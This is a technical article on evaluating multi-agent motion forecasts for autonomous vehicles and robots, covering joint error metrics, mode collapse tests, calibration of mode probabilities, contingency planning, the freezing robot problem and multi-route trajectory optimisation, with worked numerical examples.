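The predicted distribution was the same in both rows, so a large difference in mAP between two models may be weak evidence that one has the better forecast. The method can also help check a distribution, because if the distribution is right, choosing the end points that minimise the expected error should reduce the actual error. For one version of the model QCNet, doing so raised minFDE from 1.34 m to 2.96 m. Knoche and colleagues attribute this to the shape of QCNet's uncertainty, which follows the car's last known heading and so points the wrong way on a bend.

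### Scoring a whole joint future

Single-agent benchmarks score each agent separately, using the predicted path closest to the one it actually took. In a scene with several agents, the paths used for scoring can therefore come from different joint futures.

Suppose car A crosses and travels 50 m, while car B waits and travels 20 m. A forecast has two joint futures. Both cars travel 50 m in the first, and collide. Both travel 20 m in the second, and wait. If the evaluator picks the best guess for each car, A's comes from the first future and B's from the second, and the forecast scores a perfect 0 m without containing the outcome that occurred. The joint version has to use one future for everybody. With *e*<sub>*nk*</sub> as agent *n*'s error in future *k*, the two scores for *N* agents are

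separate: (1/*N*) Σ<sub>*n*</sub> min<sub>*k*</sub> *e*<sub>*nk*</sub>

joint: min<sub>*k*</sub> (1/*N*) Σ<sub>*n*</sub> *e*<sub>*nk*</sub>

Each future gets one car right and is 30 m out for the other, so the joint error is 15 m.

The separate score becomes more lenient as the number of agents grows. *Joint Metrics Matter* (2023) argues for joint scores in pedestrian forecasting, where one standard dataset averages about 26 people per scene and models get 20 guesses. The joint average error is called minSADE in *Long-term Traffic Scene Prediction via Polynomial Representations in Autonomous Driving* (2026) but avgMinADE in Argoverse 2, so readers of a results table should check whether the minimum is taken before or after averaging over agents.

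Even a joint distance error does not show whether the order of passing is right. Take two cars on perpendicular paths that cross at one point:

| | Car A ends | Car B ends | Who goes first | Mean final error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded | 6 m past the point | 6 m before it | A | – |
| Forecast 1 | 18 m past | 18 m before | A | 12 m |
| Forecast 2 | 6 m before | 6 m past | B | 12 m |

If Forecast 1 were another metre out for each car, the forecast with the wrong order would score better.

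Two other scene-level scores also fail to separate these forecasts. *MotionLM* (2023) uses the overlap or collision rate to test whether predicted paths are consistent with each other, but neither forecast has to contain a collision. *A Dynamic Scene Interaction Reasoning Framework* (2026) uses the joint displacement error, which compares the predicted and recorded positions of each vehicle relative to the others. This error is 17 m for both forecasts in this example.

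### Likelihood

Likelihood is the probability density that a forecast gave to what happened. Evaluators usually report its negative logarithm (NLL), so lower is better. Suppose the other car either yields or doesn't, and it yields in 70% of encounters of a certain kind. A model that always predicts a 70% chance of yielding has an average NLL of 0.61. Predicting 50% gives 0.69, and predicting 90% gives 0.76. The log score is "strictly proper", which means that the true probabilities get the best average score. *DD-MDN* (2026), a model for forecasting people's paths, relies on this property. If a model gives an outcome zero probability and it happens even once, the average NLL is infinite, however accurate the model is elsewhere.

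For complete paths, however, likelihood depends on precision as well as order. A forecast with the right order but too narrow a spread around each path can score worse than a vague one. *Studying the Effect of Explicit Interaction Representations on Learning Scene-level Distributions* (Mészáros, Alonso-Mora and Kober, 2025) compares versions of one network and shows that joint final error and likelihood can favor different versions. In tests at one German roundabout, the version that treated agents as independent had a worse joint final error than a version with information about whose paths might cross (14.9 m against 13.4 m), but a much better negative log-likelihood (−53 against −4).

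To test the order alone, an evaluator can add up the weights of all the joint futures in which the car that actually went first does so, and take the logarithm of that sum.

### Four measures of the interaction mode

Chen and colleagues introduced two direct measures along with their Categorical Traffic Transformer, and Hugenholtz and colleagues adapted them and added others. All of these measures label each joint future by the direction in which the two vehicles rotate around each other. Each sample is one moment in one encounter.

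- Mode correctness is the share of samples in which the most likely joint future has the recorded order.
- Mode coverage is the share in which at least one of the *K* joint futures has it.
- The mode collapse rate is the share in which an order is still feasible but none of the *K* futures contains it. This measure does not depend on which order occurred.
- Time to correct prediction is how long before the last moment when both orders were feasible the top guess was last wrong. A longer time is better.

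A forecast can score well on one of the first three measures and badly on another. In the encounter mentioned earlier, both orders stayed possible for 11 samples. The top guess of AgentFormer, a 2021 model that outputs five joint futures, had the right order in nine samples and the wrong one in two. The five futures always included the right order, so coverage was 100%. But in the nine samples where the top guess was right, all five futures had the same order, so the collapse rate was 82%. The last wrong guess came 1.5 seconds before the last sample, so the time to correct prediction was 1.5 seconds, even though the top guess had also been right for the first six samples.

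### The 2025 mode-collapse test

Hugenholtz and colleagues found 351 critical pairs among the 16,756 pairs in nuScenes. They tested on the 41 that were not in the training data. Only six of these had a full six seconds of data before one order became inevitable.

They compared AgentFormer with two simple reference models. The constant-velocity model gives one future, in which every vehicle keeps its heading and speed. The "oracle" knows each vehicle's true path but not its speed. It combines accelerating, braking and steady driving for the vehicles in conflict, discards the combinations that collide, and outputs the five with the highest average speed. With six-second forecasts, the results were:

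| | AgentFormer | Constant velocity | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mode correctness | 74.0% | 80.6% | 86.0% |
| Mode coverage | 89.3% | 80.6% | 100% |
| Mode collapse rate | 69.8% | 100% | 18.6% |
| Encounters with the top guess right throughout | 56.1% | 78.0% | 73.2% |
| Mean time to correct prediction in the others | 1.9 s | 2.3 s | 2.4 s |
| Encounters with the top guess wrong at the last moment | 9.8% | 2.4% | 0% |
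| Joint average error of the closest future | 2.86 m | 3.64 m | 3.56 m |
| Joint final error of the closest future | 6.48 m | 9.04 m | 8.41 m |

The constant-velocity baseline predicted the order better than AgentFormer's top guess did. In most of these encounters, one vehicle was apparently so far ahead that extending the current motion was enough to predict the order. A model's correctness therefore means little until an evaluator has compared it with this baseline's on the same encounters. AgentFormer's extra futures raised coverage to 89.3%, but in more than two thirds of samples they still left out a possible order.

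The oracle covered the recorded order every time but had a worse joint distance error than AgentFormer. Hugenholtz and colleagues take this as evidence that distance errors do not necessarily reflect how well a model covers interactions. The evidence is a little weaker than it looks, because the distance errors come from all vehicles at all times, while the coverage figures come only from the 41 critical pairs. AgentFormer may have gained its advantage on cars that were not in conflict with any others. Still, most papers report a single average over all traffic, and here that average ranked the models in the wrong order for anyone interested in conflicts.

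The measure counts every feasible order equally, regardless of how likely it is or how much harm it would cause, so the 69.8% is not a rate of dangerous errors. AgentFormer's collapse rate was higher just before one order became inevitable, when the drivers had usually settled the order and the alternative was improbable. The test is also too lenient in one respect, because its comfort limits mean that a model isn't penalized for leaving out an order that would require hard braking. Even the oracle had a collapse rate of 18.6%, because five joint futures cannot cover every combination in a busy scene.

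The counts are also small. AgentFormer's top guess was still wrong at the last moment in four of the 41 encounters, and constant velocity's was wrong in one. The 95% confidence intervals for these error rates, about 4% to 23% and 0.4% to 13%, overlap widely. The percentages based on samples are less precise than they look, because successive samples from one encounter are nearly identical.

Hugenholtz and colleagues tested a fourth model, the Categorical Traffic Transformer, on three-second forecasts but could not reproduce its published results. The released version gave identical guesses every time and no forecast for many vehicles, so they treated those vehicles as stationary. It got the order right in 49.3% of samples, while Chen and colleagues had reported 88.8% over all pairs of agents in nuScenes. The low figure therefore cannot be used to judge the model's design. AgentFormer dates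 from 2021, so the test also does not show how often current models miss an order.

### Larger and newer tests

Chen and colleagues had tested AgentFormer on both nuScenes and the larger Waymo dataset. It covered the recorded interaction mode for 92.0% of pairs in nuScenes, with three-second forecasts, and 43.9% in Waymo, with eight-second forecasts. Both figures include pairs that never came into conflict. The gap between them is one reason Hugenholtz and colleagues restricted their test to critical pairs.

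Waymo's interactive test set has many more than 41 encounters and, according to *Large Scale Interactive Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Driving* (2021), tests forecasts only for pairs of agents that its makers had selected as interacting. But the official scores (joint distance errors, miss rate and mAP) don't record which agent went first.

Schumann, Mészáros and colleagues (2025), in *STEP*, scored the order directly. They used drone recordings of German roundabouts, where a driver either enters ahead of a car already on the roundabout or waits for it. Going by the training sets that Mészáros and colleagues list for the same recordings, there are about 12,000 such cases. Four models trained on part of this data gave these results on the rest:

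| Model | Joint average error, closest of six | AUC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wayformer | 1.95 m | 0.974 | 0.500 |
| AutoBot | 2.14 m | 0.986 | 0.421 |
| FJMP | 2.45 m | 0.990 | 0.259 |
| ADAPT | 2.58 m | 0.990 | 0.419 |

AUC (area under the curve) is the chance that a model's predicted probability of going is higher for a case in which the driver went than for one in which the driver waited. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Calibration error is the typical gap between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. Of the four models, the one with the lowest distance error had the worst AUC and the worst calibration error. Schumann and colleagues suggest that FJMP did well because it forecasts the scene as a whole, and that Wayformer did less well because it forecasts agents one at a time.

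The AUC differences are small, and values this high suggest that most of the cases were easy to tell apart. The calibration errors also call for some caution, because six of the twelve in the full comparison, which includes other training data, are 0.499 or 0.500. These repeated values may have more to do with how the test turned sampled paths into probabilities than with the models.

The same paper retrained the models on nine different splits of Argoverse 2. FJMP's joint errors varied so much between splits that it could rank above or below Wayformer. A ranking from one training run on one fixed test set can therefore be due to chance. *STEP* did not measure mode collapse, so the 2025 test still needs to be repeated with current models on recordings like these.

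### Calibration of mode probabilities

A forecast is calibrated if the outcomes it gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. *Understanding Model Calibration* (2025) gives the example of a model that makes ten predictions with 70% confidence. The model is calibrated at that level if seven are right, and overconfident if only four are.

Suppose a model predicts whether the other car will yield in 300 encounters, and an evaluator groups them by the predicted probability:

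| Predicted chance of yielding | Encounters | Other car yielded | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 100 | 58 | 2 points |
| 80% | 100 | 79 | 1 point |
| 95% | 100 | 83 | 12 points |

The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the size of each group:

ECE = Σ<sub>*b*</sub> (*n*<sub>*b*</sub>/*N*) |*p*<sub>*b*</sub> − *f*<sub>*b*</sub>|

Here *n*<sub>*b*</sub> is the number of encounters in group *b*, *N* is the total, *p*<sub>*b*</sub> is the mean prediction and *f*<sub>*b*</sub> is the observed frequency. In the example the result is only 5 points, but the error is larger in the group where a planner is most likely to go. The forecast gave a 95% chance of yielding in that group, and the other car failed to yield 17 times instead of the expected five. An evaluator should check every group, especially those in which the planner would go.

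A forecast can be calibrated but uninformative. If drivers yield in half of all encounters, a model that always predicts 50% has no calibration error, but its predictions don't show which encounters are more likely to end in yielding. A model can improve on its Brier score, the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 or 0), only by also being informative. *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) recommends using several such measures for robots, because finite data give only a rough estimate of how often each prediction comes true.

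A planner needs the probability of each outcome, such as another car yielding, so checking a forecast often means first adding up the probabilities of several predicted paths that lead to the same outcome. In an early check in 2018, Cui and colleagues tested each path separately and found that its predicted probability closely matched how often it was the best match to the recorded path. This kind of check counts two predicted paths as different events even if the car yields in both and only its speed differs slightly.

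Good mode weights do not guarantee a good estimate of risk. *CoSel* (2026) presents a driving system that combines a car's own detections with those of roadside sensors. On 22 simulated routes, the system's mode weights had a calibration error of only 0.008. The paper also tested 15 constant-speed paths at each moment and counted how often they hit other agents, which repeated their recorded motion. The system overestimated the higher risks. Paths with a predicted collision risk of 35% hit something 24% of the time, and those with a predicted risk of 65% did so 46% of the time. But 2.9% of the paths with a predicted risk of zero also hit something, and 7.1% did when the system used only the car's own detections. Real drivers would have avoided some of these collisions, but the zero-risk cases are still more worrying than the overestimates, because a predicted risk of zero gives a planner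 no reason to slow down.

Each group needs enough encounters to support a conclusion. *EGT* (2026), which forecasts whether a robot will manage to follow a path, reports intervals that help readers judge this. In the group with the lowest predictions, the mean prediction was 6.6% and the observed success rate was 21.3%, with a 95% interval from 12.9% to 33.1%. The prediction is outside the interval, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. Rare outcomes need far more data, because an outcome that never happens in 100 encounters could still have a true rate of about 3%.

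When a model is miscalibrated, an engineer can fit a correction on separate data. *Robust lane-change intention anticipation under uncertainty* (2026) compares three ways of doing this for predicted lane changes and stresses that a correction isn't useful if it substantially reduces accuracy. There is less prior work on joint futures, and *Heteroscedastic Diffusion for Multi-Agent Trajectory Modeling* (2026) calls estimating a probability for each mode relatively unexplored.

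### Why one recording cannot verify the forecast for its scene

To check a predicted distribution for one scene, an evaluator needs the true distribution, but real recordings contain only one sample of it, as *Overcoming Limitations of Mixture Density Networks* (2019) points out. Suppose a forecast gives a 70% chance that the other car will yield, and the car yields. That result would also have been unsurprising under a forecast of 50% or 95%. If the car had gone first, the 70% forecast might still have been right. Evaluators have three partial ways around this problem.

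The first is to pool similar scenes, as every calibration table does. The result then depends on what counts as similar. *Deconstructing Pedestrian Crossing Decision-making in Interactions with Continuous Traffic* (2023) describes an experiment in which pedestrians accepted a three-second gap 27.9% of the time when it was the fourth gap in the traffic and 10.5% of the time when it was the fifth. A model that predicted 19% for every three-second gap would look calibrated on a pool with equal numbers of fourth and fifth gaps, but would be wrong about each. Some of the drop may be selection, because the people still waiting at the fifth gap had turned down the fourth. *Pedestrian crossing decisions can be explained by bounded optimal decision-making* (2024) reports that the approaching car's speed can also affect the decision, even when the time gap is the same. An evaluator should therefore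 split the pool by anything that might change the behaviour and check each part again, as long as the parts are large enough.

Repeated human trials come closer to showing the true distribution of outcomes, because the experimenter can recreate the same start. In the merging experiment by Siebinga and colleagues, nine pairs of drivers went through each starting condition ten times. If one driver in a pair goes first in five of ten trials, the 95% interval for the true probability is still 24% to 76%. With 45 of 90 trials over all nine pairs, it narrows to between 40% and 60%, but the figure then describes a mixture of pairs rather than any one pair, and people vary. *Modeling human road crossing decisions as reward maximization with visual perception limitations* (2023) reports that, in another crossing experiment, a model fitted better when each participant had their own level of visual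 noise. Frequencies measured in a simulator may also differ from those on a road.

The last option is a dataset with several futures for each start. In *The Garden of Forking Paths*, Liang, Jiang and colleagues (2019) show a pedestrian walking towards a parked car. Several predicted paths are plausible but count as errors because the recording contains only one path. They rebuilt real scenes like this in a simulator and asked people to steer the pedestrian. The dataset has 127 scenarios with an average of 5.9 human-controlled futures each, lasting up to 10.4 seconds, according to *From Recognition to Prediction* (2020). An evaluator can find the forecast's closest guess to each future and average the errors, so a forecast whose guesses all follow one route scores badly.

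This dataset tests coverage of routes well, but the annotators steered towards given destinations, so the share who took each route does not show how often people would choose it on their own. Also, a human controlled only one agent while the others followed their reconstructed paths, so the agents could not negotiate who goes first. *Multiple Future Prediction Leveraging Synthetic Trajectories* (2020) gets many futures from one past with less effort, by generating them with a random process fitted to real data. However, the generator may leave out rare outcomes, and a forecast that also misses them could still match the generated futures.

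### An order of checks

An evaluator could work through the checks like this:

1. Select the encounters before looking at any forecast. Keep the near-ties as a separate group, and count encounters, not samples. Where road users seldom interact, as on a quiet highway, *Measuring What Matters* (2025) considers simple distance errors often sufficient, and the evaluator can stop after the second check.
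2. Compute joint distance errors and overlap rates, with the number of futures that the planner will actually receive. Run constant velocity on the same encounters.
3. Measure mode correctness and coverage against the time left before one order becomes inevitable. Being wrong six seconds ahead is normal. Being wrong one second ahead may leave no room to stop.
4. List every feasible order that the forecast left out. For each one, estimate how likely it was and how hard the ego vehicle would have had to brake if it had happened. Repeat this with emergency braking limits as well as comfortable ones.
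5. Add up the probabilities for each order and compare them with observed frequencies, group by group, with confidence intervals.
6. Test the forecast on starting conditions for which repeated human trials exist, and on a location that was not in the training data.
7. Retrain the model at least a few times with different random seeds and data splits. If the ranking changes, report the range.

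## Planning when the other agent may do one of several things

Suppose the ego vehicle is approaching a crossing, and its forecast gives the other car a 10% chance of going and a 90% chance of yielding. A crash is as bad as 1,000 seconds of delay, and stopping to let the other car through adds 4 seconds. The ego vehicle can also slow down first, which adds 1 second and reveals whether the other car is going or yielding. If the ego vehicle then has to stop, that adds another 4 seconds.

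Four common ways of planning lead to three different decisions:

| Planning method | Decision | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Plan for the likeliest outcome | Go | 0.1 × 1,000 = 100 s |
| Find one path that is safe in every outcome | Stop | 4 s |
| Minimise the expected cost of a fixed plan | Stop | 4 s |
| Contingency planning | Slow, then go or stop | 1 + 0.1 × 4 = 1.4 s |

Planning for the most likely outcome needs the least computation because the planner has to avoid only one path per agent. This approach remains common even where better forecasts exist. Zhong, Yao and colleagues (2025) point out in *CoPlanner* that many recent systems generate several joint futures and then act on only one.

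A planner that guards against every outcome ignores how likely each one is, as *RACP* (2024) notes. It would stop here even if the chance of the other car going were one in a million. A planner that minimises expected cost weights each outcome by its probability, and with these figures it would go if the chance of the other car going were below 0.4%.

A contingency plan has one shared first part and a separate continuation for each way the other agent may act. It also minimises expected cost, but its later actions can depend on information that the ego vehicle doesn't have yet. In this example, that saves 2.6 seconds compared with stopping. If the other car goes with probability *p*, the contingency plan has an expected cost of 1 + 4*p* and is the best choice for any *p* between about 0.1% and 75%.

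This wide range makes contingency planning less sensitive to poor calibration. In the calibration example, the other car yielded in only 83% of the encounters where its forecast probability of yielding was 95%. That error would raise the average penalty for going without slowing from 50 seconds to 170, but the penalty for slowing first would rise only from 1.2 seconds to about 1.7.

The plan is much more sensitive to mistakes about what the other car is doing. Suppose the ego vehicle slows down and, in a fraction *e* of the cases where the other car goes, wrongly concludes that the other car is yielding. The expected cost is then about 1.4 + 100*e*, so at an error rate of 2.6% the plan is no better than always stopping.

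### What makes waiting to see safe

The figure of 1.4 seconds holds only if the ego vehicle can still stop after slowing down. Suppose it brakes gently from 10 to 8 m/s during the first second, covering 9 m, and can then brake at 5 m/s². It needs another 6.4 m to stop, so it must start at least 15.4 m from the conflict zone. If it starts 14 m away, it can stop in time by braking hard immediately, but not if it first slows gently for a second. The expected cost of slowing first is then about 101 seconds, because the ego vehicle detects that the other car is going only after it is too late to stop.

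A contingency plan is therefore safe only if its shared first part keeps every continuation feasible. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles*, express this as an optimisation over a tree with one branch for each possible outcome:

minimise Σ<sub>*b*</sub> *w*<sub>*b*</sub> *J*<sub>*b*</sub>

subject to *u*<sub>*k*</sub><sup>*b*</sup> = *u*<sub>*k*</sub><sup>*b*′</sup> for all *k* < *τ*(*b*, *b*′)

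Here, *J*<sub>*b*</sub> is the cost of branch *b*, *w*<sub>*b*</sub> is its weight, and *u*<sub>*k*</sub><sup>*b*</sup> is the ego vehicle's control at step *k*. The constraint requires two branches to use the same controls until *τ*, the first moment when the ego vehicle can tell them apart. Without this constraint, the planner could use information that the ego vehicle does not have yet.

The plan must also avoid collisions on every branch, however improbable, though it can accept slow or uncomfortable driving on an improbable one. Each branch must end in a state from which the vehicle can remain safe, such as standing still before the conflict zone. Otherwise, a five-second plan might avoid a collision but make one unavoidable in the sixth second. The ego vehicle carries out only the first step of the shared part before it plans again with new observations.

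These guarantees cover only the branches in the tree. If the forecast never includes the other car going, the plan need not allow for it. Adding branches takes more computation, and a tree for several agents grows as quickly as the number of joint outcomes. *Reachability-Based Contingency Planning against Multi-Modal Predictions with Branch MPC* (2025) limits the tree to one branching point, with one continuation for each selected outcome.

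The branching time also has to be realistic. *RACP* assumes that the ego vehicle will know the other driver's intent by then and afterwards only has to guard against the most likely one. In the merging experiment by Siebinga and colleagues, near-ties took about 1.6 seconds to resolve. If the ego vehicle in the example had to continue at 8 m/s for another 0.6 seconds before it knew the other driver's intent, it would need 20.2 m instead of 15.4 m. Branching too late is also a problem, because the shared part of the plan has to suit both outcomes for longer. The branch MPC planner therefore adjusts how long it postpones the decision.

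Some systems follow their normal plan until they detect a problem, then switch to a fallback. Zheng and colleagues call this reactive safety, and it works only if the system detects the problem in time. A car that holds 10 m/s for the second before it detects that the other car is going needs 20 m to stop, compared with 15.4 m for the car that slowed down.

Zheng and colleagues suggest that a system might treat the other driver's decision as settled once its probability exceeds a threshold such as 0.95. With the penalties in this example, that threshold would be far too low. The ego vehicle should stop hedging only when the probability that the other car will yield reaches about 99.9%.

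### Contingency planners in closed-loop tests

In a closed-loop test, the planner drives a simulated car, and its decisions affect the situations that follow. CoPlanner's tests use nuPlan, a benchmark that starts from recorded scenes and simulates each for 15 seconds. The benchmark's score, from 0 to 100, combines measures such as collisions, comfort and progress. The other agents either repeat their recorded motion or, in the reactive version, follow the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula that sets a car's speed mainly from the gap to the vehicle ahead.

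CoPlanner generates three versions of the first 4 seconds for all the agents together, and three continuations of each version up to 8 seconds. These are the results on the benchmark's largest set, with 1,118 scenarios:

| Planner | Log replay | Reactive traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion Planner | 86.87 | 75.30 |
| CoPlanner | 89.48 | 79.00 |
| PDM-Closed, rule-based | 92.84 | 92.12 |
| Diffusion Planner with refinement | 94.26 | 92.90 |
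| CoPlanner with refinement | 94.45 | 93.13 |

Without refinement, a post-processing step that improves the chosen path, generating the future in two stages raised the reactive score by 3.7 points. Scoring across several futures contributed much less. With refinement in both cases, scoring several futures gave 93.13 and scoring a single 4-second future gave 92.95. On a harder set of scenarios with reactive traffic, CoPlanner scored 78.59 and the refined Diffusion Planner scored 82.00.

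CoPlanner's scoring also differs from the contingency plan in the crossing example because it chooses one complete ego path by its average score over the three continuations. The ego vehicle therefore does the same thing in all of them. At the crossing, slowing and then always stopping would have a penalty of 5 seconds, and slowing and then always going would have a penalty of 101. Neither figure reflects the 1.4-second penalty that the ego vehicle could achieve by slowing and waiting to see what the other agent does. Frequent replanning lets the car change its path later, but the planner still undervalues slowing down in its first choice.

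Three continuations are also so few that an outcome with a probability of 10% will be missing from all of them about 73% of the time. Each version of the first 4 seconds includes the other agents' motion, so choosing the best-scoring version can favour one in which the other car happens to yield. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that their scoring does not model how likely each future is, and plan to add this.

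*CogDrive* plans a shared first part that must be safe in every predicted mode, followed by a separate continuation for each mode. The shared part lasts longer than the time between replanning cycles, so the car never has to start a continuation before the planner has run again. In closed-loop tests at intersections, the system took 40–50 ms per cycle, fast enough to replan ten times a second. But the paper gives no collision rate or other driving score for these tests, and the surrounding traffic repeated its recorded motion, so the tests don't show how well the planner handles a driver who may respond in more than one way.

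CogDrive also starts its search from a probability-weighted average of the ego paths in the different modes. As in the earlier timing example, averaging a path that goes first with one that goes second can produce a path on which both agents arrive at the same time. The planner's collision constraints should push the plan away from this path, but small differences in the starting guess may then decide who goes first.

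### The freezing robot problem

Guarding against every outcome is much harder in a crowd. *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* (Trautman, 2013) describes the freezing robot problem, which Trautman and Andreas Krause had analysed in 2010. Once a scene is complicated enough, the planner rates every path forward as unsafe, and the robot stops or makes unnecessary detours even though people walk through the same crowd without difficulty.

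The usual explanation is that uncertainty grows with time until it fills the free space. Suppose two people are walking side by side towards a robot, with their centres 2 m apart, and the robot's centre must stay at least 0.6 m from each of theirs. If the robot passes midway between them, it has 0.4 m to spare on each side. If the forecast of each person's sideways position has a standard deviation of 0.1 m, the chance that either comes too close is below 0.01%. If the standard deviation is 0.5 m by the time they meet, the chance is 38%, and any cautious planner will reject the gap.

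Trautman and Krause showed that even perfect forecasts may not solve this problem. Suppose the same two people are 1 m apart and the forecast of their paths is exact. The robot needs 1.2 m, so it can't fit between them. Each person would probably move 10 cm to the side to make room, but the forecast leaves this out because it treats people's paths as independent of what the robot does.

Their remedy is a joint model that treats the robot as one more member of the crowd:

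*p*(*f*<sub>R</sub>, *f*<sub>1</sub>, …, *f*<sub>*n*</sub> | *z*)

Here *f*<sub>R</sub> is the robot's path, *f*<sub>1</sub> to *f*<sub>*n*</sub> are the people's paths, and *z* is everything observed so far. The model, called interacting Gaussian processes, combines a separate forecast for each agent with a factor that makes joint futures unlikely if any two agents come too close. Futures in which everyone moves aside a little become likely, and the robot follows its path from one of them.

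They rejected the simpler approach of predicting how people will respond to each robot path. A model in which everyone gives way implies that the robot can control the crowd, which could make the robot aggressive and dangerous. The fixed-response model, in which the other car always brakes if the ego vehicle keeps going, has the same weakness.

Trautman tested the joint model in a busy dining hall at the California Institute of Technology, with 488 robot runs in total. Trautman and Patel, in *Real Time Crowd Navigation from First Principles of Probability Theory*, give the results for three of the planners. A run counted as unsafe if the robot could not get through without a collision:

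| Planner | Unsafe runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Separate forecasts | 80 of 126 | 63% |
| Joint model | 25 of 89 | 28% |
| Joint model with several possible goals per person | 21 of 108 | 19% |

The comparison overstates the benefit somewhat, because the planner with separate forecasts had more of its runs in dense crowds. Based on its failure rate at each density, the best joint model would have been unsafe in about 32% of runs if it had faced the same mix of densities. That is still half the rate of the planner with separate forecasts. Above about 0.8 people per square metre, where people stood nearly shoulder to shoulder, all the planners failed consistently. People steering the robot by remote control did better than the planners at every density.

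In a later test on 61 recorded walks, each planner took one walker's place and received that person's next position as its goal. A faster version of the joint model came within 0.21 m of somebody in 8% of runs, compared with 5% for the original walkers and 32% for a widely used reactive planner. Trautman and Patel acknowledge that knowing the walker's next position may have helped all the planners.

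The main objection to the joint model is that it replaces one assumption with another, that people will make room, and somebody looking at a phone may not. If each of the two people in the 1 m gap independently moves aside 95% of the time, both do so only about 90% of the time. In the dining hall, the experimenters also tried a method that assumes all agents avoid each other in a prescribed way. It behaved erratically with noisy tracking data and did not respond to a lone person walking straight at the robot.

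A robot can rely on cooperation more safely if it treats cooperation as one branch of a contingency plan. It can move towards a gap that doesn't exist yet, as long as it can stop if nobody makes room. Stopping takes half a metre for a robot moving at 1 m/s and braking at 1 m/s². A car at 10 m/s has to decide whether to stop when it is much further from the gap and has seen less of how the others are responding.

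### Games with several equilibria

Game-based planners predict the other agents by working out what each would do given the others' plans. There can be more than one equilibrium, as in the crossing game, and a planner that finds only one may prepare for an equilibrium that the other agents don't follow.

So, Stachowicz and Theodorou (2022), in *Multimodal Maximum Entropy Dynamic Games*, keep several. Their method starts a number of searches in parallel from different initial guesses. Each search looks for a local equilibrium, a set of plans that no agent can improve by making a small change to its own. The method removes duplicates and gives each remaining equilibrium a probability. It then updates these probabilities from the other agents' actions:

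*b*<sub>new</sub>(*a*) ∝ *b*<sub>old</sub>(*a*) × *p*(*u* | *a*)

where *b*(*a*) is the probability of equilibrium *a* and *p*(*u* | *a*) is how likely the observed action *u* would be under it. Suppose a car behind may overtake on the left or the right with equal probability, and it makes a steering movement that is four times as likely if it is going right. The probability of the right-hand equilibrium rises from 50% to 80%. A second movement like it raises the probability to 94%.

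One test used a simulated race in which the car behind was faster and had sole responsibility for avoiding a collision. The leading car could stay ahead only by blocking. The test compared three planners for the leading car as the other car tried to overtake on one side and then the other. With a planner based on repeated best responses, the leading car was overtaken both times. With one that tracked a single equilibrium, it blocked the first attempt but not the second, because the planner kept predicting the first side even after the other car had turned. With the planner that tracked several equilibria, it blocked both attempts.

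This last planner drove down the middle of the track while the other car's intention was unclear. Averaging over two outcomes was sensible here because the middle was a good position for blocking either side, but it was dangerous in the earlier obstacle example because the middle was occupied.

The race is an illustration with only a few runs, so it gives no success rate. The method is also not guaranteed to find all the equilibria, and two of its modelling choices could cause problems at a crossing.

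One assumption is that the ego vehicle will learn which equilibrium applies after a single time step, whatever it does. In the example with the 1.4-second plan, slowing down is worthwhile because it provides information. If the planner expects to get the same information at the next step without slowing down, it may keep postponing the slowdown.

The other is the initial probability of each equilibrium, which the method sets higher for those that are better for the ego vehicle. In the crossing game, the ego driver gets a payoff of 2 for going first and 1 for going second. With its temperature parameter set to 1, the method would start with a 73% probability that the other driver yields, before observing anything about that driver. Later observations can correct this, but there may be little time for them near a conflict zone.

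### Optimising several routes in parallel

An optimiser that improves one starting path usually stays in that path's homotopy class. If it starts with a path to the left of a pedestrian, it will usually refine that path even when passing on the right would be better. *Topology-Driven Parallel Trajectory Optimization in Dynamic Environments* (de Groot, Ferranti and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by running several optimisers at once.

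The planner, T-MPC, first searches for up to four rough paths that pass the pedestrians in different ways. A separate optimiser refines each path, with added constraints that keep it passing the pedestrians in the same way. All the optimisers use the same cost function, so the robot can compare the results directly and choose the one with the lowest cost. A second version, T-MPC++, also runs an ordinary optimiser without a rough path to guide it.

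In simulation, the robot drove along a corridor 6 m wide with 4, 8 or 12 pedestrians, who reacted to it and to each other. Without pedestrians the trip took 12.9 seconds. With 12 pedestrians, the results over 200 runs were:

| Planner | Mean time | Standard deviation | Runs without a collision | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ordinary optimiser | 14.0 s | 1.5 s | 90% | 13 ms |
| TEB Local Planner | 14.9 s | 2.4 s | 92% | 9 ms |
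| T-MPC | 14.1 s | 1.3 s | 90% | 18 ms |
| T-MPC++ | 13.6 s | 1.0 s | 93% | 20 ms |

The TEB planner also considers several homotopy classes, but treats moving people as fixed obstacles when distinguishing the classes. T-MPC++ was clearly faster and more consistent than the ordinary optimiser. The difference in safety, 14 runs with a collision against 20, could be due to chance. T-MPC without the extra optimiser was no better than the ordinary optimiser, probably because 12 pedestrians allow up to 2<sup>12</sup> = 4,096 classes and the planner tries only four.

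T-MPC plans several routes for the robot but makes only one prediction for each pedestrian, which is that they will continue at constant velocity. The prediction mattered more for safety than the number of routes. When de Groot and colleagues gave T-MPC++ the same motion model that controlled the simulated pedestrians, the share of runs without a collision rose from 93% to 98%. On a real pavement, nobody can give the planner the pedestrians' true model, so it would need several predictions for each person as well as several routes for the robot.

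In a trial with a real robot among five people in a space of 5 by 8 m, people had to take evasive action in 7 of 124 encounters with the two ordinary planners, and in none of 121 with the two that optimised several routes. One of the ordinary planners sometimes failed to find any feasible path and could not recover quickly. Having more than one optimiser made this less likely. The participants did not know which planner was running, and all preferred the ones that optimised several routes. The trial was small, with five minutes of driving per planner.

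### Switching back and forth

A planner that keeps several options open can also keep switching between them. If it rates passing on the left and passing on the right almost equally, a little noise in the tracking data can change which one is rated best from one planning cycle to the next. The robot then swerves, or drives straight on between the two options, and people nearby can't tell which side to choose.

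De Groot and colleagues reduce this by multiplying the cost of the previously chosen class by 0.75. If the current route has a cost of 10, the robot switches to another only if its cost is below 7.5. In their tests, the planner failed to find a feasible path more often when it had no preference for the previous class. Trips took longer when the robot had to stay in its class for as long as the class existed. In the trials with a real robot and one pedestrian, the planner still changed sides when the pedestrian did.

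CogDrive instead requires the shared first part of its plan to remain valid whether the other car yields or passes. If the forecast alternates between the two, the car's motion therefore shouldn't change abruptly. This works only while a shared part exists. Eventually the car must choose, and a preference for the previous choice is then useful again.

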